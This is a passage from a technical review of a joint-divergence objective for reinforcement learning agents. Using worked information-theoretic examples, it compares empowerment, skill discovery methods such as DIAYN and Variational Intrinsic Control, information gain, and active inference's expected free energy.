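Both divisions are exact. In this one, the information term measures how much better the reverse predictor guesses the actions than the policy already does from the inputs so far. If the reverse predictor is accurate, this term equals the directed information from actions to inputs. It is zero for the copying agent, because the policy alone determines every action. In the earlier division, the agent gains 9 bits from copying, but the control term rises by the same amount, so the total is unchanged.

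A second algorithm by Gregor and colleagues uses nearly the same reward but has no separate skill variable. One network chooses actions from the history, and another guesses each action from the history and the final observation. The reward is the sum over the steps of log(guess probability) − log(policy probability). *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) shows that this reward is biased in stochastic environments. The algorithm in effect treats the whole path as the agent's option, but the reward scores only the path's actions and not its states. This causes no bias in a deterministic environment, because the actions determine the states. When chance also affects the states, the algorithm can converge to a solution with less than the maximum empowerment.

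### Why past actions are interventions

An agent that reacts to its inputs can also mistake correlation for influence. Suppose a lamp is either lit all day or dark all day, with equal probability, and the agent usually presses left after seeing it lit and right after seeing it dark. If the agent records its presses and the lamp's later state, but not what it saw first, its presses will seem to affect the lamp. If it chose left or right by tossing a coin instead, it could see that the presses have no effect.

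Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, build this test into the definition of empowerment. They remove the agent's controller, leaving an "empty shell" with a body, sensors and actuators, and drive the actuators with an independent source of randomness. Any correlation between the actions and later sensor readings must then come from the effects of the actions. They add that an agent can sometimes work out these effects without experimenting, such as when it can observe the full state of the system at each step.

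Hafner and colleagues follow Ortega and Braun in treating past actions as interventions. They remove these actions from the latents and condition the remaining terms on do(past actions). *Convergence of Bayesian Control Rule* (2010) explains that the aim is to predict observations from actions, as effects from causes, rather than to predict both together. Otherwise the agent could repeat the earlier mistake with the random left turn.

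The do-operation applies only to past actions. Future actions stay in the joint distribution, where they may depend on inputs that have not yet arrived. Generalised empowerment can therefore include the agent's reactions to its inputs as well as its influence on them, even when the agent has handled its past actions correctly.

### Adding a skill

For skill discovery, the agent draws a skill z, follows it for a fixed number of steps, and then draws another. The policy depends on the current skill, so the actual distribution is p(z) × π(a | x, z) × env(x | a). The target has a reverse predictor for the skills and a prior over actions:

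τ(x, a, z) = τ(x) × τ(z | x) × τ(a)

The divergence then has three terms:

KL( p ‖ τ ) = E log[ env(x | a) / τ(x) ] + E log[ π(a | x, z) / τ(a) ] − E[ log τ(z | x) − log p(z) ]

The first term is the control term. Hafner and colleagues write it with p(x | a), but the factors of their actual distribution give env(x | a), the environment's response to the actions. The second term is the action cost from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and the third is the information bound for skills.

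*Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) describes Variational Intrinsic Control, the method of Gregor and colleagues, as empowerment with options in place of actions and final states in place of sensor readings. The derived bound comes closer to this method when the reverse predictor uses only the inputs received during one skill, and its information term is the same when the predictor uses only the skill's first and last states. Variational Intrinsic Control lacks the bound's other two terms.

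Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, proposed a method known as DIAYN that is closer to the full derivation. It maximises

I(state; skill) + H(action | state) − I(action; skill | state)

The last term is meant to let an observer identify skills by their effects, since an observer cannot see an action that changes nothing, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it. Expanding the second and third terms leaves H(action | state, skill), which equals the derived action cost under a uniform prior, up to a constant and a change of sign.

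| | Derived objective | Variational Intrinsic Control | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse predictor receives | Whole input sequence | First and last states | One state at a time |
| Distribution over skills | Fixed, or dependent on past inputs | Learned or fixed | Fixed and uniform |
| Action term | Divergence from a prior | None | Entropy, with weight 0.1 |
| Control term | Yes | None | None |

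The action term matters because skills can be perfectly distinguishable even if each one stays in a single state of its own. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, on grid worlds, the optimum of their full objective instead divides the states equally among the skills, and each skill visits its share evenly.

DIAYN also weights its terms differently from the divergence. With eight equally likely skills, the derived skill term cannot exceed 3 bits each time the agent draws a skill. DIAYN gives a reward of up to 3 bits at every step, so an agent that follows one skill for 100 steps can collect up to 300 bits. DIAYN also multiplies the action entropy by 0.1, a value that Eysenbach and colleagues chose by experiment. The derivation explains why both terms appear, but it does not produce the weights that DIAYN uses.

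Neither method has the control term, which, with uniform preferences, favours inputs that remain unpredictable even when the actions are known. Hafner and colleagues also propose an extension that follows from using a sequence of skills, in which the agent chooses actions that suit its current skill and also take it to places where many other skills will work.

### Using options and keeping them open

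The derived quantity is realised empowerment, because every average in the divergence is over what the agent actually does. The original measure was potential empowerment. These two properties and the problem of reactions distinguish the main versions of empowerment. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives formulas for the first two versions below and for a later generalisation in which actions and observations can come from different periods.

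| Version | What it compares | Maximised over behaviours? | Can it count reactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klyubin and colleagues, 2005 | A preplanned action sequence and one later input | Yes | No |
| Capdepuy, 2011 | Directed information from actions to observations | Yes | No |
| k-step realised empowerment | The agent's actions and one later input | No | Yes |
| Generalised empowerment | All its future actions and inputs | No | Yes |

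An experiment by Salge and colleagues shows how much potential and realised empowerment can differ. Their agents, in a world of blocks, estimated their empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions. One type of agent could dig down but could not climb back up. It usually stayed on the surface, where its score was high because it counted all the places it could reach by digging. Digging would have trapped the agent and lowered its score. Realised empowerment would not count the holes this agent could dig but never does.

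Realised empowerment and channel capacity agree under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose an agent starts in a known state, plans its whole sequence of actions in advance, has an accurate reverse predictor and has nothing else to maximise. Choosing a policy to maximise realised empowerment is then the same problem as finding the channel capacity, and gives the same value.

Even then, an agent that seeks high potential will behave differently. For example, an agent's first action might take it either to a room with four useful doors or to a dead end, and in the room its second action chooses a door. An agent that moves towards the state with the greatest potential always enters the room. An agent that maximises realised empowerment over both actions enters it only 80 per cent of the time. This makes the five possible endings equally likely and gives the agent log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, whereas always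 choosing the room would give it 2 bits. The dead end is useful to this agent only because going there makes its first action less predictable.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an agent of the first kind, which moves towards states from which it can reach the most futures. Hafner and colleagues list this method among agents that maximise empowerment. The divergence gives the information bound that the method uses to score a state, but not the maximisation over action distributions or the rule of moving towards high-scoring states.

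The gap widens when the agent has a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues its goal deterministically generates no directed information beyond what its actions reveal about the goal. If it has four equally likely goals, it generates at most 2 bits, however many options its surroundings provide. In one of their examples, a robot decides what a person can control for three steps. If the robot gives the person seven switches irrelevant to their goals and blocks everything else, the capacity is 9 bits, but a person who keeps trying to reach their goal realises none of it. If the robot instead lets the person move towards their goal, the capacity is only 3.70 bits, but they realise 2 bits and always succeed.

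Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five possible outcomes. The simulated person had one of five goals and always took the action most likely to achieve it. The average capacity was 0.585 bits, and the person realised 0.497 bits, or 85 per cent of it. Yet the state with the highest capacity also had the highest realised information in only 57.8 per cent of the environments. These conditions favoured agreement between the two measures, because every outcome was a possible goal and the person had no irrelevant options.

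Among the skill-discovery methods, Variational Intrinsic Control comes closer to potential empowerment when it learns its distribution over skills, because it then adjusts the source as well as the behaviours. Gregor and colleagues use the result to estimate a state's empowerment, limited to what the agent has learned to do. DIAYN keeps the distribution uniform, so its skill information can fall short of the capacity when some skills have the same effect. But when Eysenbach and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated running robot, the distribution learned by Variational Intrinsic Control favoured its more diverse skills. Only those skills got enough practice to improve, and the method soon used just a handful.

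## How does information gain come out of the joint divergence?

Hafner and colleagues derive information gain from the joint divergence by using latents that represent things an agent may never know for certain, such as what is behind a closed door or how a machine works.

### Four terms for an unknown rule

Their worked case uses the parameters of the agent's world model. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with a fixed probability z, which the agent doesn't know. Its actions are deterministic, so they need no latent of their own. The actual distribution combines the agent's belief about z with the inputs that its actions help to produce:

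p(x, z) = p(z) × Π p(x_t | earlier inputs)

The target is a model with a prior over z and a prediction for each input:

τ(x, z) = τ(z) × Π τ(x_t | earlier inputs, z)

With past inputs x⁻ and future inputs x⁺, the earlier four-term upper bound on the joint divergence becomes:

E KL( p(z | x⁻) ‖ τ(z) ) − E[ log τ(x⁻ | z) − log p(x⁻) ] + E KL( p(x⁺ | x⁻, z) ‖ τ(x⁺ | x⁻) ) − E[ log τ(z | x) − log p(z | x⁻) ]

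The four terms are, in order, simplicity, representation learning, control and information gain.

Suppose the agent starts with a uniform belief about z, presses the button once and sees the lamp light. The terms for simplicity and representation learning determine what it should now believe. If it keeps the uniform belief, the simplicity term is zero and the average surprise of the lit lamp is 1.44 bits. If it updates by Bayes' rule, the simplicity term rises to 0.28 bits, but the average surprise falls to 0.72 bits, giving a total of 1 bit, the lowest possible. The remaining quantity, log p(x⁻), is constant.

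The control and information gain terms concern future inputs. A reward factor in the target can make some inputs preferable to others. The information gain term has a minus sign, so the agent can lower this part of the bound by seeking inputs it expects to be more informative about z, although the control term may also rise and offset the reduction.

An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step, so Hafner and colleagues also break the information gain into a sum over future steps:

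Σ E[ log τ(z | inputs up to step t) − log p(z | inputs before step t) ]

Each term in the sum is an intrinsic reward for what the agent learns from one new input. Any error in the agent's intermediate beliefs makes the sum smaller than the information gain from the whole sequence. If the agent's inference is exact, the two are equal. For the button, the expected gain is 0.28 bits from the first press and 0.20 bits from the second, which add up to the 0.48 bits that two results provide about z.

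### Hidden states and unknown rules

When z is a hidden state, the information gain term rewards the agent for making observations that tell it about z. Hafner and colleagues give the example of an agent that opens a door to see the objects behind it. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) studies similar behaviour in a T-shaped maze. The reward is in one of two arms, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. If the agent thinks both arms equally likely, visiting the cue provides 1 bit of information. A second visit provides none, unless the reward could have moved since the first.

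When z is a parameter, the term rewards experiments that reveal how the environment works. These experiments lose their value as the agent learns. If the button has lit the lamp nine times and left it dark nine times, the expected gain from the next press is only 0.035 bits, about an eighth of the gain from the first. The lamp is still as unpredictable as a fair coin, so an agent that sought surprising inputs would keep pressing, while one that sought information gain would soon prefer a button it hadn't tried.

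Hafner and colleagues argue that information gain steers an agent towards varied but predictable inputs, rather than wherever its model makes the largest errors, and that this reduces the model's future errors.

An agent can be uncertain about states and parameters together. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, therefore use two separate terms:

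state gain = H(observation) − E H(observation | state)

parameter gain = H(next state) − E H(next state | parameters)

In their experiments the agents could see the true state of the environment, so the state gain dropped out and only the parameter gain encouraged exploration. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) calls the parameter gain "novelty" and connects it to Lindley's theory of experiments and to active learning, in which a learning system chooses its own training examples.

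### Pairing representations with exploration

A learned representation, such as a compact code for camera images, summarises what an agent has sensed. Pairing each representation with an information gain term is meant to give what Hafner and colleagues call a "temporally consistent objective".

The agent can decide where to point its camera before an image arrives, but afterwards it can only adjust its representation to fit the image. If a designer keeps the representation-learning term but drops the information gain term, the agent values an informative image only after it has arrived, which is too late to affect where it points the camera.

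Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, designed SLAC, the earlier example of this omission, to learn control from images. At any moment, SLAC's objective combines the probability of the images so far with the probability of acting optimally from then on. Each step contributes differently depending on whether it has happened:

| Step | What SLAC's objective contains |
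|---|---|
| Past | How well the latent state predicts the image, minus how far the belief moved from the model's prediction |
| Future | Reward, plus a term that keeps the policy close to a prior over actions |

When time advances by one step, the image terms replace the reward and action terms for that step. Hafner and colleagues object to this change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related drawback. Their approximation makes training easy and stable, but it loses some of the benefits of a full solution, including actions that reduce uncertainty.

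Leaving out the exploration term may still be reasonable if the designer wants the representation only as a means of earning reward. The agent then has the same goal throughout, and if it could plan perfectly, it would open a door whenever the contents of the room might affect its reward. The information gain term gives it a reason to open the door even when it expects no reward. Hafner and colleagues defend this by arguing that knowledge may be useful later, perhaps for another task.

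Adding the term doesn't guarantee consistency either, because the gap between the four-term bound and the joint divergence changes as the agent learns, unless its inference is exact. The bound also includes the control term, so a designer who only adds an exploration bonus to an existing reward is still not minimising the joint divergence.

### Where the future inputs come from

The information gain term is an average over latents and future inputs, and its value depends on how the two are paired. Hafner and colleagues take every average under the actual distribution. In the actual distribution for the button, nothing links the belief p(z) to future inputs. Once the past is fixed, a value of z drawn from the belief is independent of what the agent will sense next. The term then becomes

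E[ log τ(z | x) − log p(z | x⁻) ] = −E KL( p(z | x⁻) ‖ τ(z | x) )

A KL divergence is never negative, so this quantity is never positive. It reaches its maximum of zero when the model's posterior given the future inputs equals the agent's present belief, so an agent that maximised it would avoid informative inputs.

Hafner and colleagues don't work through an example, but their definitions are enough to calculate one. Suppose a coin is under one of two cups, left or right, with equal probability, and a sensor reports its position correctly nine times in ten. After either reading, the model gives the reported position a probability of 0.9. The log ratio inside the average is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85, when the coin's position z matches the reading, and log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32, when it doesn't.

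If the agent imagines the future with its model, it first draws a position for the coin and then a reading that depends on that position. The two match 90 per cent of the time, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, about +0.53 bits, which is the usual information gain. If the position and the reading are independent, they match only half the time, and the average is 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 2.32, about −0.74 bits.

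A better sensor makes the difference larger:

| Sensor accuracy | Reading drawn from the model (bits) | Reading independent of z (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −0.13 |
| 90% | 0.53 | −0.74 |
| 99% | 0.92 | −2.33 |

With readings from the model, the agent would choose the 99 per cent sensor. With independent readings, it would choose the useless one.

The two results differ because z can stand for the coin's position or for the agent's guess about it. The position affects the reading, but a guess drawn from the agent's belief doesn't. In Hafner and colleagues' actual distribution, z is the guess, so the true mutual information between z and the next reading is zero. Barber and Agakov's information bound then falls below zero by the error in the conditional distribution, which is 0.74 bits here.

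Actions and skills don't have this problem, because they affect later inputs. The parameters of the agent's policy do too, and Hafner and colleagues say the actual distribution would need a link from these latents to the inputs. For state estimates, they add a link only from past inputs to the latent, so the estimate is still independent of a future sensor reading.

### Beliefs that depend on data through optimisation

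When they discuss learning from a fixed dataset, Hafner and colleagues explain that the parameters depend on the inputs only through the optimisation that produces φ, the settings of the agent's belief, so they can write the belief as p(z) even though the agent has fitted it to data. This explanation covers past inputs but doesn't repair the information gain term as written, because an agent deciding whether to consult the sensor has not yet optimised anything using the reading.

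The repair is to average over the belief that the agent will hold after the reading. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, write the actual distribution in this way, as p(x) p(z | x). The information bound then becomes

E KL( p(z | x) ‖ p(z) ) − E KL( p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x) )

The first part is the information gain, and the second is the error in the updated belief. With exact inference and two equally likely readings, the coin example gives 0.53 − 0 = 0.53 bits. This version requires φ to describe a rule for turning any possible reading into a belief, not just the agent's current belief. An encoder, a network that maps inputs to beliefs, can serve as such a rule if the agent also applies it to future inputs.

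Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, say much the same about optimisation as Hafner and colleagues. They note that researchers usually omit the observation from the notation because the belief results from an optimisation that depends on it. But they include it to distinguish the updated belief from the earlier one. Information gain is the difference between those two beliefs, so a formula that uses the same belief for both cannot measure it.

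Imagining the future with a model also gives the term the right sign. Hafner and colleagues list planning with a learned world model as one way to approximate future inputs, along with running the current policy and replaying past experience. This is consistent with their warning against assuming that future inputs already follow the target, as long as the world model differs from the target, for example because the target also contains a reward. Millidge and colleagues similarly propose using an accurate model for predictions and a biased copy of it for preferences.

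### How current methods link beliefs to imagined inputs

Independence between beliefs and imagined inputs is still a practical difficulty. Agents often represent beliefs about unknown probabilities with Dirichlet distributions, because updating one only requires adding to a count. Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, points out that the usual way to keep these updates simple is to treat the parameters as independent of the states and observations the agent imagines. The information gain about the parameters is then exactly zero. It is not negative because the calculation compares the agent's belief with its own updated belief, which is the same, rather than with a separate target posterior.

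Nuijten and colleagues keep observations and parameters together in the assumed form of the belief, so the information gain doesn't vanish. But Waldeck notes that their formulation covers uncertainty over a finite set of known models, and an agent that has to learn its sensors and movements from scratch needs a more general one. Waldeck gives each imagined step its own copy of the agent's current belief and adds one count to that copy for the step's imagined outcome. This restores the information gain, and in two grid worlds the resulting planner learned its model and reached the goal in every episode.

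The copies don't share what they learn, so the planner can count the same discovery more than once. For the button, counting the gain from the first press twice gives 0.56 bits, although two presses provide only 0.48 bits. Waldeck's planner limits this error by replanning after each real step.

Neural network methods often use an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same data. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that an agent cannot calculate the gain from a transition until it knows the next state, so to plan ahead it has to average over the next states it considers possible. With an ensemble, this expected gain equals the disagreement between the members' predictions. Suppose one of two members gives a lamp a 90 per cent chance of lighting and the other gives it 10 per cent. Their disagreement is 0.53 bits, the same as the gain from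 the coin sensor, because seeing whether the lamp lights gives evidence about which member is right. If both members say 50 per cent, the disagreement is zero, even though each member is now less certain about the lamp than before.

In *CIG* (2026), the agent computes an exploration reward at each step of an imagined sequence. It generates these sequences by running its policy in a world model for a fixed number of steps, starting from states sampled from past experience. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses predicted information gain for a small world that the agent can store in a table, but a retrospective measure for a neural network. This measure compares the network's estimate of the state after an observation with its earlier prediction. The updated estimate therefore depends on the new observation, as the repaired version of the information bound requires.

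Both kinds of score still depend on the quality of the model. Suppose the coin sensor gives random readings, but the agent's model treats it as 90 per cent accurate. The agent predicts a gain of 0.53 bits from the first reading, and its belief moves by 0.53 bits when the reading arrives. The retrospective score therefore matches the prediction, although the agent has learned nothing about where the coin is.

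## Does minimising the divergence reward information, or does the term cancel?

In the derivations of empowerment, skill discovery and information gain, an information term enters the joint divergence with a minus sign, so more information lowers the divergence if nothing else changes. Hafner and colleagues conclude that minimising the divergence under an expressive target better satisfies the agent's preferences and increases the mutual information between inputs and latents. But the preference term contains the same mutual information with a plus sign.

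### The same information appears twice

When the preferences are over inputs, the preference term compares τ(x) with the inputs that follow each value of the latent. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) inside the logarithm splits this term in two:

E KL( p(x | z) ‖ τ(x) ) = KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) + I(x; z)

The information bound is the true information minus the average error of the learned conditional:

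E[ log τ(z | x) − log p(z) ] = I(x; z) − E KL( p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x) )

The joint divergence is the first quantity minus the second, so I(x; z) cancels:

KL( p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z) ) = KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) + E KL( p(z | x) ‖ τ(z | x) )

This again follows from the chain rule. The earlier switch and lamp example, where the target differed from the actual distribution, shows the cancellation numerically.

| Quantity | Parts (bits) | Total (bits) |
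|---|---|---|
| Preference cost | 0.13 input mismatch + 0.53 information | 0.66 |
| Information bound | 0.53 information − 0.18 belief error | 0.35 |
| Joint divergence | 0.13 input mismatch + 0.18 belief error | 0.31 |

The same thing happens when the preferences are over latents, because that preference term equals KL( p(z) ‖ τ(z) ) + I(x; z).

Millidge and colleagues write the joint divergence in two forms. From the longer form, they conclude that minimising the divergence requires maximising information. The shorter form, given a few lines later, contains only the input mismatch and the belief error. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, warns that minimising the divergence isn't guaranteed to increase information gain.

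The identity also shows how factorised and expressive targets differ. A factorised target penalises mutual information because it is part of the belief error. An expressive target that matches the actual conditional reduces this error to zero, which removes the penalty on mutual information but adds no reward for it. The claim in the poster by Hafner and colleagues that an agent with an expressive target maximises mutual information is therefore too strong.

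### What a perfect reverse predictor leaves

Let the latents be actions, as in the derivation of empowerment. If the reverse predictor is perfect, only the input mismatch remains. With N possible inputs and uniform preferences over them,

divergence = log N − H(x), where H(x) = I(x; a) + H(x | a)

The last quantity, H(x | a), is noise, meaning the uncertainty about the inputs that remains when the actions are known. The agent maximises input entropy, so one bit of influence lowers the divergence by as much as one bit of noise. Minimising the divergence therefore rewards information, but only as part of input entropy.

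An agent with no latents has this same objective. Hafner and colleagues call it input density exploration, in which the agent seeks rare inputs, and distinguish it from information gain, which accounts for inherent randomness. They present their derivation as a principled reason to combine empowerment with input density exploration, but with a perfect reverse predictor, the combination has the same value as input density exploration alone.

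*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes empowered agents as maximising the entropy of future states under the constraint that those states, or the observations they produce, are controllable. The divergence includes the entropy but not this constraint.

### A clear room and a noisy room

Consider an agent whose sensor has eight possible readings. Its target is uniform over the readings, and it chooses between two actions with equal probability. In a clear room, each action always produces its own reading. In a noisy room, the same four readings are equally likely whatever the agent does. The reverse predictor is perfect in both rooms. It identifies the action with certainty in the clear room and gives each action a probability of one half in the noisy one.

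| Room | Information (bits) | Noise (bits) | Preference cost (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Noisy | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises empowerment, whether potential or realised, chooses the clear room, but one that minimises the divergence chooses the noisy room. The noisy room gives it 1 bit less information but lowers its preference cost by 2 bits, because the readings that follow each action are closer to uniform. Minimising the divergence therefore reduces the mutual information here, contrary to Hafner and colleagues' conclusion.

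Changing the input preferences could make the noisy room less attractive, but it would not restore a reward for influence. Suppose a third room shows the clear room's two readings at random, regardless of the agent's actions. The information is zero, but each reading appears as often as in the clear room, so the divergence is the same 2 bits. The two rooms' divergences would be equal under any input preferences because, with a perfect reverse predictor, the divergence depends only on how often each input occurs, not on what caused it.

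Hafner and colleagues say that their empowerment objective encourages an agent to avoid "actions that have no predictable effect". We can test this claim on the choice of room by treating that choice as another action and assuming that the clear and noisy rooms share no readings. The agent can then produce three distinguishable results: one clear reading, the other clear reading, or some reading from the noisy room.

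| Objective | Time in noisy room | Information (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise realised empowerment | 1/3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| Minimise the divergence | 2/3 | 1.25 | 0.42 |

The first agent makes the three results equally likely. It still visits the noisy room, because the readings there show where it went. The second agent makes all six readings equally likely. Four of them occur in the noisy room, so it spends most of its time there, where its actions have no predictable effect.

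A designer could subtract an extra empowerment bonus from the divergence. When the agent has to commit to one room, any weight above 1 on this bonus would make it choose the clear room. But a single objective was supposed to remove the need to choose a weight for a separate bonus.

### Skills

Another problem with the derived skill-discovery objective is that its target has a reverse predictor for the skills but treats inputs and actions as independent. For example, the agent could have two equally likely skills in the clear room, with a uniform prior over actions.

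| How the skills behave | Control term (bits) | Action cost (bits) | Skill information (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each always takes a different action | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Both act at random | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Learning two distinct skills brings no benefit, because the action cost cancels the skill information. If the agent acts at random in the noisy room, its divergence is only 1 bit.

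The practical methods reward distinct skills because they use different terms or weights. Variational Intrinsic Control gives the distinct skills 1 bit and the random ones 0. DIAYN puts a small weight on action entropy, so it gives the distinct skills 1 bit per step and the random ones 0.1. With a weight of 1, it would reward both equally.

### When the two objectives agree

With an imperfect reverse predictor and uniform input preferences, the divergence is

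log N − I(x; a) − H(x | a) + predictor error

Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising realised empowerment if the last two terms are constant, or change by equal amounts, across the behaviours the agent can choose. For the agent to choose the more informative of two behaviours, the difference in information only has to outweigh the differences in noise and predictor error. If the noisy room had less than 1 bit of noise, the agent would choose the clear room. When the preferences aren't uniform, differences in how well the inputs satisfy them also matter.

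#### Noise that does not vary with behaviour

The earlier four-button panel meets the condition because its lamp has no noise, so the policy that maximises the information also minimises the divergence.

If noise is the same everywhere, minimising the divergence and maximising information lead to the same choice. Suppose two rooms each have 1 bit of noise. In the first, the two actions lead to separate pairs of readings, and in the second, both lead to the same pair. The first room has 1 bit of information and a divergence of 1 bit, while the second has 0 bits of information and a divergence of 2 bits, so the first room is better under both objectives.

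Hafner and colleagues say that input entropy is constant in environments that are deterministic or have the same noise everywhere. This is true if the agent's policy is also deterministic. If the agent randomises its actions, only the noise H(x | a) is constant. In the clear room, for example, the input entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and 1 bit if it chooses at random. This difference gives the agent a reason to use its influence.

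#### An imperfect reverse predictor

Predictor error can push the agent towards either room. An untrained predictor that always gives the two actions equal probability is correct in the noisy room but has an error of 1 bit in the clear room. This error raises the divergence in the clear room to 3 bits, but the divergence in the noisy room stays at 1 bit, so the agent has even more reason to choose the noisy room.

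An overconfident predictor can have the opposite effect. If it is 99 per cent sure of one action after every noisy reading, its error in the noisy room is 2.33 bits and the divergence there is 3.33 bits. An agent whose predictor is accurate in the clear room would then choose the clear room instead. In this example, the predictor's confidence after noisy readings has to exceed about 93 per cent to change the agent's choice.

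Training would remove this advantage as the predictor learned that the noisy readings carry no information about the actions. If the designer fixes the predictor in advance, or restricts it to models that can't represent a uniform guess, the advantage can last, giving the agent a continuing reason to produce inputs that match the predictor's confident guesses. Hafner and colleagues say that an agent becomes better at maximising mutual information as the target's conditional improves. That improvement does bring the bound closer to the true mutual information, but it also shrinks the predictor error, the only part of the divergence that depends on how actions relate to inputs.

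#### A target that discounts noise

The designer can also remove the reward for noise by combining the environment's dynamics from the maximum-entropy target with the reverse predictor from the empowerment target:

τ(x, a) ∝ env(x | a) × τ(a | x)

If the agent plans its actions in advance, the dynamics cancel and the objective becomes

−E[ log τ(a | x) − log p(a) ] + constant

The agent now maximises the information bound alone. Without the constant, the clear room scores −1 bit and the noisy room scores 0, so the agent chooses the clear room. The score can be negative because the target's probabilities don't sum to one. If the designer rescaled them to sum to one in each room separately, the divergence would be zero in both rooms and the agent would have no preference.

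A related method discounts sensor noise. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, studied agents that should visit a wide range of states but see only noisy observations of them. They proved that

H(state) ≥ H(observation) − H(observation | state)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between state and observation. As with actions, subtracting the noise from the input entropy leaves the information.

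Grid-world experiments tested this idea by comparing agents that maximised observation entropy with an ideal agent that could see the true states. When the sensors had little noise, the agents covered the states almost as evenly as the ideal agent. With noisier sensors in the same grid, they still obtained varied observations but covered the states much less evenly. In a third grid, one block gave almost random observations and another gave nearly deterministic ones. An agent that simply maximised observation entropy couldn't tell reliable observations from unreliable ones. A second agent, with a penalty for observations that many different states could have produced, obtained more of the reliable observations and came closer to the ideal agent. To compute the penalty, it needed to know in advance how its sensor turned states into observations.

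Even after we discount noise, some varied inputs aren't useful. *How to Explore with Belief* (2024) gives the example of an agent that raises its observation entropy by turning its camera in every direction, which does not help with its task. Realised empowerment also rewards this behaviour if it counts the whole sequence of images.

### Can a world model keep the agent away from noise?

So far the agent has had uniform preferences over its inputs. The best reply to the noisy-room objection is that putting a world model in the target changes these preferences, because τ(x) then measures how well the whole class of models can predict an input sequence, averaged over the latents and parameters. Hafner and colleagues argue that the agent will settle in a "niche" where it sees inputs in proportion to how well it can learn to understand them, and will avoid inputs its model class cannot predict.

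But an agent that sees inputs in proportion to their predictability still sees the unpredictable ones. Suppose the model gives each of the two clear readings a probability of 1/4 and each of the four noisy readings 1/8. The agent should see each noisy reading half as often as each clear one, but there are twice as many noisy readings, so if it could move between the rooms, it would spend half its time in each. If it only wanted probable inputs, it would choose the clear room, where the average surprise is 2 bits rather than 3. The divergence subtracts the entropy of the inputs from the average surprise. That entropy is 1 bit in the clear room and 2 bits in the noisy one, so the divergence is 1 bit in either room.

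A learning model can favour the noisy room even more strongly. In one example, a flexible world model starts with a uniform prior over all distributions of the eight readings. The agent takes ten readings, with exact inference and a perfect reverse predictor.

| Behaviour | Average surprise (bits) | Input entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear room, always the same action | 14.25 | 0 | 14.25 |
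| Clear room, random actions | 21.54 | 10 | 11.54 |
| Noisy room | 27.24 | 20 | 7.24 |

The noisy readings are the most surprising, as the reply assumes, but compared with the other readings they have more extra entropy than extra surprise, so the noisy room has the lowest divergence. A flexible model can learn that the readings are random and estimate how often each one occurs, even though it can't predict the next one. Hafner and colleagues add that information gain from the latents stops the agent from settling on a trivial solution. The table already accounts for this, because with exact inference the information about the model's parameters cancels just as information about actions does.

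The reply works better if the model class cannot represent the noise. Suppose the world model predicts readings from actions, but must give one reading a probability of 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 equally among the other seven. With a uniform prior over actions, the divergence equals the average error of these predictions, by the chain rule. The divergence is 0.15 bits in the clear room and 2.63 bits in the noisy room, so the agent chooses the clear room.

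However, a room where both actions always produce the same reading would suit the agent equally well. The model's error there is also 0.15 bits, although the agent has no influence over the reading. If the designer lifted the restriction, a fully trained model would predict the correct distribution of readings for each action in all three rooms. The divergence would be zero in each, and the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

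## How does the joint divergence differ from the expected free energy of active inference?

The joint divergence grew out of active inference, the neuroscience theory that treats perception and action as forms of inference. Karl Friston and Thomas Parr, who work in that field, co-wrote the paper with Hafner. An active-inference agent interprets the inputs it already has by minimising variational free energy. It chooses what to do next by scoring each plan with a different quantity, expected free energy.

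### What expected free energy measures

Let z be a hidden state and x the inputs that would follow from a plan. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge and colleagues give the standard definition, which in the present notation is

G = E[ log p(z) − log τ(x, z) ]

Here p(z) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state under the plan, before it sees x, and the average is over the states and inputs it predicts. If the agent's inference is exact, the target is its preferences over inputs times its updated belief, τ(x) p(z | x). The definition then becomes

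G = −E log τ(x) − I(x; z)

The first term is the average surprise of the inputs when the agent measures them against its preferences. The second is information gain, which lowers the score. The same quantity also equals

G = KL( p(x) ‖ τ(x) ) + H(x | z)

Active inference calls these two terms risk and ambiguity. Risk is the mismatch between predicted and preferred inputs. Ambiguity is the noise that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Both forms are still in use. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) gives them side by side, includes information gain about the model's parameters as well as its states, and adds a new term for information gain about the model's structure.

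Suppose a hidden state has two equally likely values, and an agent can look at one of two screens. The clear screen shows a different reading for each value. The noisy screen shows one of four other readings at random. The agent prefers eight possible readings equally, so each has a surprise of 3 bits.

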